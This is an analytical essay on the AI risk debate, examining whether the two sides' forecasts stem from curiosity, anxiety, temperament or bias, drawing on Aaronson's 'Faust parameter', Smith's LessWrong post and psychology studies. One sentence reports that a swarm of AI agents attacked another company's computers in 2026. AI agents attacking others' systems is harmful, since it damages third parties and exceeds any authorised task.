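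### "Technically sweet"

Some people build dangerous things because building them is fascinating. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the atomic bomb, said at his 1954 security clearance hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works. He had opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but his resistance faded when a much more elegant design appeared in 1951.

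The beauty of the physics made Oppenheimer build first and argue later. That is a serious fault in someone who makes weapons, but it isn't a false belief, and he did not say the physics had made him think the bombs were harmless.

Geoffrey Hinton echoed him in 2015. He told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", the *New Yorker* reported at the time. He carried on with the research, but his enjoyment of it had not made him an optimist. When he left Google in 2023, the *New York Times* reported that he no longer quoted Oppenheimer's remark. His forecast of how soon AI would be smarter than people had changed, but there is no sign that he had stopped enjoying discoveries.

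### The Faust parameter

In early 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, named "curiosity and wonder" as a central part of why he wanted systems like ChatGPT to exist (*Should GPT exist?*, 2023). He also proposed quantifying this taste with a "Faust parameter", named after the scholar in German legend who sells his soul for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson said his own might be as high as 2%.

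Some readers took this for his p(doom), but the two numbers measure different things. A p(doom) is a forecast, and a Faust parameter is a value. If *p* is the risk that someone believes in and *F* is the risk he would accept, he should go ahead, as far as knowledge is concerned, only when *p* < *F*. People can therefore oppose each other for different reasons:

| | Would accept a 2% risk | Would accept a 0.1% risk |
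|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is 1% | Go ahead | Stop |
| Believes the risk is 10% | Stop | Stop |

The two people in the top row agree about AI but disagree about what knowledge is worth, so research on AI systems will not bring them together. The two in the left-hand column should be talking about evidence, because they want knowledge equally badly and disagree about AI. Someone who says that an accelerationist is "only in it for the thrill" treats either disagreement as a defect in the accelerationist's character, and so never finds out which disagreement they are having.

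A taste for discovery is open to moral criticism. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and most people have never been asked whether they care about the greatest questions in mathematics. A person's right to risk his own life to learn something does not extend to risking everyone else's. This objection is much stronger than calling Aaronson a thrill-seeker, and he could answer it. Part of his answer is that he does not rely on curiosity alone. He put the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. On those figures, the expected lives lost and saved roughly cancel out, so even a modest love of knowledge could decide the question. He concluded that AI research should proceed "with extreme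 caution".

Aaronson's estimate of the risk matches the most he would accept, which could raise suspicion of bias. He gave the Faust parameter first and the forecast only after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pressed him about the 2%, so the first number may have influenced the second. Love of discovery is a value, but it can also distort a forecast. One test of whether it has is how he responds to bad news. If his Faust parameter is 2% and he comes to believe that the risk is 10%, then by his own standard he should want to stop, unless he thinks AI would save more lives than it endangered. If he instead finds a new reason to say 2% every time the evidence gets worse, the charge of bias is justified.

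Aaronson also explained his own view by a motive. Bullies and school administrators had tried to hold him back as a gifted child, and he had spent his life defending clever people against those who feared them. Being told to fear an AI because it might be cleverer than he is felt like being told to join the bullies. He called this "my emotional answer" to an emotional question. He also considered whether he was simply an academic conformist, but pointed out that he had publicly said things much more likely to get him into trouble than saying AI was frightening.

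Aaronson then gave arguments that do not depend on his childhood. The doom view often relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a brilliant AI might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson thinks this is possible but takes some effort to bring about, because education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their abilities. His main historical example is the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted more of the best scientists. Whatever his childhood was like, this is weak evidence about machines, because it is a single war fought by human beings who shared a biology.

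### The charge of psychopathy

Clarke's charge that accelerationism feels "vaguely psychopathic" is harsher than calling it a thrill, but Clarke argues for it. Powerful inventions, Clarke says, have always brought disaster as well as benefits. Gunpowder changed war, the printing press helped to cause religious wars, and deep-water ships carried slaves. Clarke argues that AI is likely to be more powerful than any of these, so it will probably kill many people even if it goes on to cure disease. Clarke says accelerationists must know this, and that by promoting AI with little thought for the consequences, they implicitly approve of them.

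The history is sound, but the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and a minister who builds a road knows that somebody will die on it. He accepts the deaths for the sake of the road's benefits, and nobody takes this as a sign of psychopathy, a severe lack of empathy and remorse. It would be fair to ask whether he had compared the deaths with the benefits and paid for crash barriers. Accelerationists can be asked the same about the risks of AI, and can show their figures if they have made the comparison and paid for precautions. Those who have done neither deserve criticism for carelessness.

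Andreessen makes the same mistake about his opponents. In a manifesto that Prospect quotes, he attributes to people who want caution a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". Advocates of caution want slower AI because they think it will save lives. If they are wrong, people will die of diseases that AI could have cured, but those deaths would be a terrible, unintended side effect of their policy. Clarke thinks slowing AI may lead to more mass graves in the long run. Both sides foresee deaths from the other's policy, and each is tempted to conclude that the other does not mind those deaths.

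Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped to found effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, objected to the Berkeley residency for people who make videos about AI because it would cause "mass anxiety", which he considered more dangerous than AI products. He was at least talking like someone who cares whether people suffer. But a reader of Clarke's essay traced the movement to the philosopher Nick Land, whom the reader called "explicitly anti-human", and claimed that Verdon would not care if people died as long as entropy increased. Verdon and his co-founder wrote in 2022 that their movement had no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Someone who holds that view could still want human beings to live long and happy lives alongside machines, or could think human extinction acceptable if something more intelligent took over. Most people would find the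 second position appalling and can reject it without diagnosing anyone, but they would have to ask Verdon which he believes before attributing it to him.

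## Anxiety and temperament as explanations

Critics suspect accelerationists of feeling too little and people who hold the doom view of feeling too much. Most of these critics offer only a word, such as Andreessen's "hysterical". The fullest version of the explanation is *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post Michael "Valentine" Smith published on the website LessWrong in June 2025. Smith joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, knows the worried people well and shares some of their worry.

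### Smith's hypothesis

Smith's parents told him that every generation has expected the end of the world. In their youth, people warned that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Later, people feared the millennium bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. His father thought that people who cannot face their own deaths project that fear onto the world. Smith doubts that fear of death explains all of it, but he thinks his father was partly right.

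His own suggestion is that many very clever people went through something painful in infancy, such as not being held, before they had words or even the idea of another person. It would work roughly like this:

1. The old pain colours how the world looks to them as adults, so the world seems full of horror.
2. An infant cries so that somebody will hold it. The adult instead tries to make other people see the horror.
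3. When many such adults get together, they agree that things are terrible. This feels a little like comfort, but nobody has been comforted, so they describe the horror more loudly.

Under this hypothesis, the fear would grow whether or not the danger grew. Smith compares the fear to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

He offers this as one of a family of plausible mechanisms and says he is not sure anything like it is happening. He also says that "there's a real concern" about AI, and that he had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He suspects that some people use a real problem "as a microphone", and so describe it for effect instead of accurately. He expects them to answer that the problem is real. He already agrees with that, and it does not show that their fear is proportionate.

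Smith's evidence is mostly personal. At a retreat in about 2015, he was telling a man that humanity ignores its real problems when the man said Smith seemed upset and offered him a hug. Smith began to cry. He still thinks those ideas were "sensible and well thought out", so his story shows that distress can accompany good reasons, but not that it replaces them.

### The test for 2028

Smith proposed that if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it did in mid-2025, with equally dire warnings, the community should stop and consider whether its emotional problems were more urgent than its plans for AI. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. Agreeing on a test in advance makes it harder to invent excuses later.

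Smith chose the date because of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others had published that April, in which AI transforms the world within a few years. One reader replied that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts expected human-level AI between 2032 and 2037, and that a normal-looking 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of published forecasts. Smith answered that he had not known this.

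His mistake is easy to understand. As another reader pointed out, surprising predictions get more attention, and *AI 2027* had its own website, elaborate animations and a video. If ten careful people publish forecasts and only the most frightening one becomes famous, outsiders will think forecasters are more alarmed than they are, even if none of the forecasters is anxious.

Kokotajlo, who also joined the discussion, said he had believed in the short timeline when he wrote the scenario but now put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 at 50%. His forecast had moved back by about a year over the past year. Someone joked that, extrapolating from this, things were fine. Smith's Shepard tone would lead one to expect a catastrophe that recedes by a year every year, but a single revision doesn't establish a pattern, and honest forecasters sometimes have to revise their forecasts.

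A more basic objection was that a quiet 2028 would show that powerful AI takes longer to build, but would be little evidence of how dangerous it will be once built. Smith replied that he was asking a different question, which was what people would see if distress rather than facts was driving the talk of doom. He suggested that distressed forecasters would keep predicting AI too early, but thought that watching for this would be a slow and noisy test.

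So far the errors have mostly been underestimates. In Todd's comparison of forecasts with results, experts, superforecasters and the general public all expected too little progress. Smith was writing about different people, so the comparison does not show that he was wrong about them. But his test depends on things feeling basically as they did in mid-2025, and they no longer do. By the autumn of 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked another company's computers. If LessWrong's members are more frightened in January 2028 than they were in 2025, the cause may be Smith's mechanism or what has happened since, and his test cannot separate the two.

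One reader saw no reason to blame trauma in particular, even if the predictions did turn out to be distorted. This is a serious problem for Smith, who gives no figures about anybody's childhood. People also cannot check the hypothesis against their own memories, because they would not remember an injury from before they had words. Other explanations fit equally well. Friends may alarm each other, or, as another reader suggested, believing the world is ending may be a convenient excuse for ignoring unpaid bills and dirty dishes. One man who thought a catastrophe before 2030 was plausible said Smith's description did not match his experience at all. He naturally drifted towards calm until a new result from an AI company made him check whether he had been too optimistic.

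The hypothesis also covers only one community. It does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried, or why so many of the AI researchers in Grace's survey took the danger seriously. Smith could suppose they all had unhappy infancies too, but then he would be inferring the trauma from the fear it is meant to explain.

### What a debunking argument needs

Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds debunking arguments in debates about colour, mathematics, morality, religion and much else. They all move from a claim about what does or doesn't explain a belief to a low opinion of the belief's credentials. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the usual form, which has two premises:

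- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why a person believes something.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process is "off track", meaning that it does not follow the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

Flipping a coin is an off-track process. Somebody who learns that she holds a belief only because a coin came up heads should give it up. Kahane also mentions a doting mother who would admire her son's actions just as much if he did the opposite. In both cases, the person would believe the same thing whether or not it was true. A critic who attributes someone's view of AI to anxiety has to show that the same applies to that view.

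As Anscombe's objection to Lewis showed, finding a cause of a belief is not enough to discredit it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of his belief that Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason for it.

Kahane's main example is a theory about Karl Marx, who suffered from an agonising skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease led to his ideas about alienation. Even if it played a part, it might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reasons to believe, or given him an idea for which he then looked for good reasons and found them. A debunking argument works only if we can rule out both possibilities.

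The argument would likewise not undermine the concerns of a worrier who takes up AI safety and later collects good evidence for them. But Kahane warns that a search for reasons can also fail to track the truth. If she remembers every frightening experiment and forgets the reassuring ones, she has many reasons, but her temperament still determines what she believes.

A debunking argument removes a justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false, so it can succeed against both sides at once. A critic might show that, whatever the facts were, a researcher would put the risk from AI at 30% and an investor would put it at 0%. The risk would then be as uncertain as if neither had given an estimate.

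### Does the worry follow the evidence?

The premise needs a small change for forecasts, because a belief cannot respond to a catastrophe that has not happened yet. It should be about whether a worried person would have been less worried if the signs had been different, for example if AI had stopped improving in 2020.

One reader of Smith's post described such a history. Between 2004 and 2007 he expected AI far smarter than people to arrive between 2035 and 2045. By about 2018 he had largely given up that forecast, because nothing like ChatGPT existed. Then OpenAI's language model GPT-3 made him nervous again, and its successor brought him back to his original dates. His temperament probably didn't change twice in 15 years, but the state of AI did. This account relies on one man's memory of his own opinions and is more about when AI will arrive than how dangerous it will be. But anyone with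 a long record of public statements could be checked in the same way.

Beliefs can also change much faster than temperament. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people at Harvard before and after they attended a public event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who put it at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. They had not become more anxious by temperament in that time. But a frightening talk can change people's mood as well as their information, and the poll cannot show which change raised their estimates.

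Temperament is also better at explaining how much people worry than what they worry about. Anxious people could just as easily fixate on pandemics, wars or their own health. If anxiety produces high estimates of AI risk, the people who give them should overestimate other dangers too. A researcher could ask several hundred AI scientists how likely various bad events are in the next year, such as a large bank failure or a fatal crash on a particular airline, and then compare their answers with what happened. If the scientists with the highest p(doom) overestimated these ordinary dangers, that would be evidence for the anxiety explanation. If the scientists least worried about AI underestimated them, their low estimates of AI risk would deserve the same suspicion.

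Even then, the size of the bias would matter. Suppose, to use an invented figure, an anxious temperament doubles the odds a person gives to catastrophe. Someone who would otherwise have said 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, now says 2 to 9, or about 18%. Temperament would have to multiply the odds by 99 to move someone from 1% to 50%. A moderate bias could explain a slight disagreement between two colleagues, but not the gap between an expert who dismisses the danger and one who expects to die of it.

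### Fear, anger and happiness

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. This was true whether people were fearful or angry by disposition or the experimenters had aroused the emotion. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but angry people tend to feel certain and in control, while frightened people do not.

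Lerner was also involved in research on a real danger, terrorism. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), Americans who reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 mainly with anger generally thought further attacks less likely than those who reacted mainly with fear did.

If these findings apply to AI, temperament can make people too calm about it as well as too alarmed. An accelerationist who is furious with regulators might underestimate the danger for much the same reason that a worrier overestimates it.

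A large replication makes this less certain. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans online. Participants described how fearful, angry and happy they generally were. They then rated how likely various good and bad events were to happen to them, and chose between safe and risky ways of dealing with an imaginary pandemic. The table shows some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. Optimism about bad events means thinking they are unlikely.

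| | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about good events | −0.18 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.36 | −0.28 | 0.38 |
| Preference for the risky choice | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Human extinction is a bad event, so the second row is the most relevant to the doom view. In that row, angry people were more pessimistic than others, even after Lu and colleagues adjusted for how fearful and happy they were. After the same adjustment, however, anger was associated with optimism about good events. The title of Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, is a fair summary. An angry accelerationist may therefore be too optimistic about AI's benefits, but the replication gives no reason to think that his anger makes him too calm about its dangers.

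Happiness is a better candidate for explaining calm. Cheerful people tended to think bad events unlikely, and the correlation was about as strong as the one between fear and pessimism. Anyone who attributes a researcher's worry only to her anxious temperament should expect the same argument about his own calm.

Neither explanation would account for much. A correlation of −0.36 means fear accounts for about 13% of the variation in how optimistic people were about bad events. Some of that may not be bias, because people who are ill or poor have more to fear and are right to expect more trouble. The replication also left out the experiment in which Lerner and Keltner deliberately induced emotions, so it cannot show that fear causes pessimism. All of these people were judging their own lives or an imaginary pandemic, subjects that few of them had spent years researching.

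### Personality and opinions about AI

Studies of personality and AI mostly concern students and everyday uses of AI. They often measure neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry, sadness and other unpleasant emotions easily. In *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, students who scored high on neuroticism had more negative than positive attitudes to AI. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, a survey of medical students in China, found that students who were more neurotic worried slightly more about data privacy and security (regression coefficient 0.05, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09).

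These results fit the idea that anxious people dislike AI more, but a student's worry about patients' records is different from a prediction of human extinction, and it is weak evidence about people who build AI for a living. I found no study that compares AI researchers' anxiety or personality with their p(doom). Critics who attribute those researchers' views to anxiety are therefore guessing, as are defenders who insist that the researchers are unusually level-headed.

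*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looks for explanations other than anxiety or temperament. It surveys AI experts and compares their opinions about AI safety with one another, with how soon they would like human-level AI to arrive, and with how well they know the field's main concepts. If two experts disagree because one has never come across an argument, explaining the argument may help, and there is no need to assess either expert's personality.

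The next questionnaire of this kind could easily include questions about temperament, but the results would need careful interpretation. If anxious researchers gave higher estimates, anxiety might be distorting their forecasts, or their forecasts might have made them anxious.

### When the belief causes the fear

According to *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, people who tend to interpret uncertain events as catastrophes, or who find uncertainty hard to bear, may suffer more from fears about humanity's future. It also describes how public debates, media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen those fears. If someone reads that a famous scientist expects disaster, believes it and then sleeps badly, the belief has caused the anxiety.

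Kokotajlo is a small example of someone whose mood followed his forecast. He told Smith's readers that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his expected dates move further away again, after several years in which they had not. If he had an emotional need for the danger to be close, we would not expect him to enjoy seeing it recede. But he may not understand his own needs, and Smith's hypothesis is about feelings that people cannot see in themselves.

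Knowing whether a person's anxiety came before their worry about AI would often settle whether temperament explains the worry. Temperament is a more plausible explanation for someone who had panic attacks as a teenager and discovered AI risk at 25 than for someone who was cheerful until he read the research. Old diaries, medical records and friends' memories could help establish the order, though critics on the internet rarely have access to them. A survey could follow thousands of students from the start of their degrees and test whether the more anxious students are more likely to become worried about AI.

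Fear can also be the right response. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object has the quality the emotion attributes to it, so fear is fitting when something is dangerous. A passenger who sees an engine on fire is frightened, and nobody thinks her fear discredits her report of the fire. The harm does not have to be probable, since most people would be afraid of an operation that killed one patient in ten.

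Judging whether fear of AI is fitting requires first deciding how dangerous AI is. A critic who calls the fear neurotic has assumed that the danger is small, and someone who admires it as a sane reaction has assumed that it is large. Calm, too, is fitting only if there is little to fear.

Fear can do harm even when it is warranted. Smith argues that alarm is useful in a burning house, where everyone has to get out at once, but not in a house that is sinking into quicksand over several decades. People cannot stay terrified for that long without becoming exhausted, and he thinks frightened people also lose track of ordinary morality. He had seen members of his community deceive others about what their projects were for, and he admits that his own past "isn't pristine". This argument is the most useful part of his post because it does not depend on claims about anyone's infancy or on whether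 the danger is exaggerated. Several readers who rejected his date agreed about burnout. One of them thought people should rest more now, rather than wait until 2028 to relax, and work harder as the danger gets closer.

### Caution at the same forecast

Temperament can affect a person's opinion of AI without affecting her forecast of its effects. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation will probably end their back pain but has a 2% chance of killing them. Both believe him. One has the operation and the other lives with the pain. The second patient may be more timid, but she has not misjudged the odds, and giving her more statistics will not change her mind.

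A cautious person and a bold one may make the same forecast about AI but have different Faust parameters, Aaronson's term for the highest risk a person would accept. An interviewer could check for this by asking each of them whether AI companies should go on if the risk were definitely 5%, then 1%, then 20%. If they give the same answers, temperament has at most affected their forecasts. If their answers differ, they disagree at least partly about how much risk is worth taking.

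The original emotion experiments linked fear to both pessimistic estimates and cautious choices. In the replication, fearful people were more pessimistic, but there was no clear sign that they avoided the risky choice. Angry people were somewhat more willing to gamble in the imaginary pandemic, although they expected more bad events in their own lives. If AI researchers are similar, which nobody has tested, a critic should look for the effects of anxiety in their forecasts and not assume that it makes them too cautious at any given level of risk.

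The policies people support can diverge even further from their forecasts. In the study of attitudes after 11 September, angry people thought further attacks less likely than frightened people did, yet supported tougher policies. Someone who knew only which policies each group favoured would have guessed wrong about which group thought attacks more likely.

A critic might try to debunk a person's caution in the same way as her forecast, by saying that she finds a 1% risk of extinction unacceptable only because she is timid. Kahane thinks that debunking arguments are most powerful against beliefs about value, because people often hold these on intuition alone. But he adds that such arguments assume there are truths about value that intuition could get wrong. A timid person cannot be mistaken about how much risk of extinction is too much if there is no fact about it. If there is such a fact,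 a bold person's view needs as much defence as hers, since he may accept a 1% risk only because he has always enjoyed taking chances.

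## Why people see motives mainly in their opponents

Few people in the dispute about AI attribute their own views to a motive. Scott Aaronson, who traced part of his attitude to childhood bullies, is an exception. Most say that they followed the evidence and that something else must have swayed their opponents. Psychologists have found the same pattern in disagreements about much smaller things.

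### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is people's tendency to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) first asked 24 Stanford students about eight well-known biases, such as letting self-interest influence one's idea of the greater good. The students rated how strongly they and the average American show these biases on a nine-point scale. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

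Stanford students may really be less biased than the average American, so the psychologists asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was still 0.80 points, down from 1.44. The students did not rate themselves better than their classmates on shortcomings that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination or fear of public speaking. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport thought they were less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, and equally prone to those that people eventually recognise. The biases that are hard to notice were mostly also the more embarrassing ones, so vanity may explain part of the difference.

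Telling people about a bias did little to make them see it in themselves. The psychologists asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that most people overrate themselves. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had done so, while the other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. If about half of the 91 really were better than average, at least 14 of those 60 were wrong.

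The last experiment was closer to a real disagreement. Twenty pairs of strangers took a test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one person in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the person with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. After reading a description of this self-serving tendency, people in those pairs rated how much their own score had influenced their opinion of the test, and how much their partner's score had influenced their partner's. On a seven-point scale, they rated the influence at 4.30 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves.

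Most of that gap came from the winners, who rated the losers' bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. The losers saw almost as much bias in themselves (3.40) as in the winners (3.60). The groups were small, and there was no clear difference on a second question, about "self-protective" tendencies. But if the result carries over to AI, people who have done well from the industry will more easily see resentment in its critics than self-interest in their own contentment.

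### Naive realism

Apart from the wish to think well of oneself, one of the two main sources of the blind spot identified in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) is that people look for their own biases by introspection. They rarely find any, because biases mostly work unconsciously. An executive remembers weighing the arguments about AI, while his critics see only that he reached a conclusion he profits from.

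Sharing those memories may not convince the critics. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) describes experiments in which people read and heard detailed reports of what others had been thinking. They believed the reports but still thought the others were more biased than themselves.

The other source is naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. A naive realist expects reasonable people to agree with him. When someone doesn't, he first wonders whether that person lacks some information. If she doesn't, he concludes that she is biased.

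This may be why experts attract so many accusations about their motives. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have clearly heard the arguments about AI, so a naive realist who disagrees with either has to find some other fault in him. Jensen Huang's remark about "ulterior reasons" fits this pattern.

Ballantyne also cites a study of American and Canadian students' opinions of the US president's decision to invade Iraq. Students who disagreed with the decision attributed it more to self-interest than students who agreed with it did. The study does not show which group was right about his motives. In the dispute about AI, too, people's opinions of someone's motives tend to go together with their opinions of that person's position.

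### Love and hate

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges asked people on both sides of a conflict why each side fights. Motive attribution asymmetry is people's tendency to explain their own side's aggression mainly by love of their group and the other side's mainly by hatred. Americans rated the motives of the political parties on a seven-point scale. Israelis and Palestinians used a four-point scale to explain why many people on each side supported attacks across the Gaza border.

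| Who answered | Whose motives they rated | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Democrats and Republicans | Their own party's | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| | The other party's | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | Israelis' | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| | Palestinians' | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | Palestinians' | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| | Israelis' | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Israelis said that love motivated their own side more than hatred did, while Palestinians said that hatred motivated Israelis more. At least one group must be wrong, but the figures do not show which. Palestinians saw almost as much hatred as love in their own side, so people do not always describe their own motives in flattering terms.

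In a survey of another 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate (correlation −0.23) or vote for a peace deal (−0.15). Both correlations are weak, and giving up on peace may lead people to attribute the violence to hatred, rather than the other way round.

A small financial incentive reversed the pattern. Waytz and colleagues asked 331 Democrats and Republicans about the other party's motives and offered about half of them a chance at a $12 bonus for an accurate answer. Participants without the offer rated the other party's hate higher than its love (5.27 to 3.89), while those with the offer rated its love higher than its hate (4.70 to 4.35).

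This does not prove that the money made people more accurate. The experimenters had said they would compare the answers with those of the other party, so participants could try to win by guessing how their opponents would describe themselves, and those descriptions may be too kind. The offer did make participants somewhat more optimistic about reaching agreement (3.52 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale), which suggests that some had really changed their minds, but it did not clearly make them more willing to negotiate. Only about a fifth of the participants in the two American studies were Republicans.

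Both sides of the AI dispute say they want to save lives, and some people on each side suspect the other of not caring who dies. A researcher could test whether the asymmetry appears in this dispute by asking accelerationists and people who hold the doom view to rate how much each group cares about human life, and paying some of them for accuracy. Behaviour, such as donations to medical charities, would be a better check on the answers than what each group says about itself.

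### From "wrong" to "biased"

The asymmetry may have causes besides vanity and poor introspection. The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias* (2022) that thinking someone is wrong tends to commit us to thinking he is biased. According to a review in Public Discourse, Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. People's views about the correct answer therefore affect whom they consider biased.

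Suppose a forecaster has spent ten years interpreting new AI results as signs of great danger. A reader who thinks the results were harmless sees ten years of mistakes in the same direction, which is what Kelly means by bias. A reader who thinks the results were alarming sees a good record, and thinks the first reader is biased for missing it. Both readers could reach these conclusions without being vain.

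A review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people can be systematically wrong without being biased. Someone who always makes the same mistake in long division is not biased, and neither were people who long ago believed that the sun goes round the earth because their evidence pointed that way. Kelly answers that he wants to capture what is theoretically important about bias, even if his account departs from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

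As in the example of the sun, an engineer who mostly sees AI systems working well and a safety tester who mostly sees them fail may each have beliefs that fit their evidence. If either is wrong, showing them the other's evidence would help more than looking for a motive.

Kelly thinks some accusations of bias are better than others. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he speculates that people with accurate, unbiased views of a subject tend to be better at judging whom to trust about it, which makes their views more accurate still, while people with biased views tend to trust the wrong sources and their views get worse. This is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone find out which group they are in, since people in both groups think their own views are accurate and unbiased.

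People can suspect bias without first deciding what the right answer is. In an extract from the book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kelly recalls Plato's suggestion that philosophers are the people most likely to have true courage. Readers suspect Plato of bias because a philosopher would give this sort of answer and hardly anyone else would. A chip maker who concludes that making AI safe will take more chips invites the same suspicion, as does a safety charity that concludes that money is best given to safety charities.

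### Ballantyne and the high-flying pilot

Ballantyne asks when it is reasonable to dismiss someone's disagreement as the result of bias. He considers four lines of reasoning:

- **"I am right, so she is wrong, and since she is clever and well informed, she must be biased."** Anyone could use this to dismiss anybody, including people who know far more than they do.
- **"The evidence is overwhelming and she still rejects it."** This works against someone who believes that the earth is flat, but most disputes that people care about have no such evidence.
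- **"Something that usually distorts judgement applies to her."** At a school music contest, a man thinks Aksel played better than Kirsten, and turns out to be Aksel's father. It is reasonable to discount his opinion, unless he is also a trained judge who has learned to overcome this kind of favouritism.
- **"One of us is biased and it isn't me."** The philosopher Richard Fumerton defends a version of this, while admitting that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk".

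Most accusations about money or fear in the AI dispute resemble the argument about Aksel's father. Ballantyne warns that this argument can "explode in our hands", because the same distorting factor may apply to the person making it. If an investor dismisses a safety researcher because her income depends on her opinion, he has to explain why his income doesn't discredit his own opinion. People also seldom look for anything that might offset an opponent's bias, such as a good forecasting record.

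The investor can't reliably tell whether he is biased by looking inward. Ballantyne compares people in his position to the pilot of a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair her thinking without her noticing. When she works out how much fuel she has left, the answer will seem right to her whether or not she is short of oxygen, so rechecking her reasoning is not enough and she needs an oxygen detector.

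Good ways to detect bias are hard to find. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own opinion, but this can leave people more convinced of it. Written forecasts are more dependable, at least for questions that events will settle. Benjamin Todd learned from such forecasts that he had been too cautious.

Ballantyne concludes that people should hold many of their controversial views with less confidence. If people in the AI dispute became less confident, those who are certain that AI will kill everyone should lower their estimates of the risk, and those who are certain that it won't should raise theirs.

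He accepts some accusations of bias. He thinks it is reasonable to discount the views of Aksel's father, and of climate scientists whom the oil industry pays to deny that people are changing the climate. But he asks for a reason to trust one's own judgement about who is biased, and few people can give one in a dispute as difficult as the one about AI.

### Johnston's 10,000 posts

Accusations of bias multiplied after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to mislead the public. Johnston (2026) investigated the accusers in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

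He spent a few weeks following the backlash. Using AI tools, he searched for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting these attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and arguing that existing liability laws can take the place of new regulation. All nine had been around for a long time and surged after Coxon resigned.

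Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that oppose regulation, such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. His list also includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has investments to protect, and the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. But some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

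He also admits that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He complains that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only one side has money behind it.

Johnston's evidence is weaker on whether the industry organised the backlash. People post about whatever is in the news, so attacks on AI safety would probably have surged after Coxon's resignation even if nobody had coordinated them. Payments, shared instructions or identical wording would be better evidence of a campaign. Johnston also collected posts from only one side. If he had collected posts praising Coxon in the same way, he might have found a similar network of accounts with ties to safety charities and their donors.

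His categories can also make a reason look like a tactic. The claim that liability laws are sufficient may be wrong, but it is an ordinary policy argument that a lawyer with no interest in AI could make. Counting it alongside "doomer cult" shows how often people used it, but not whether it is true.

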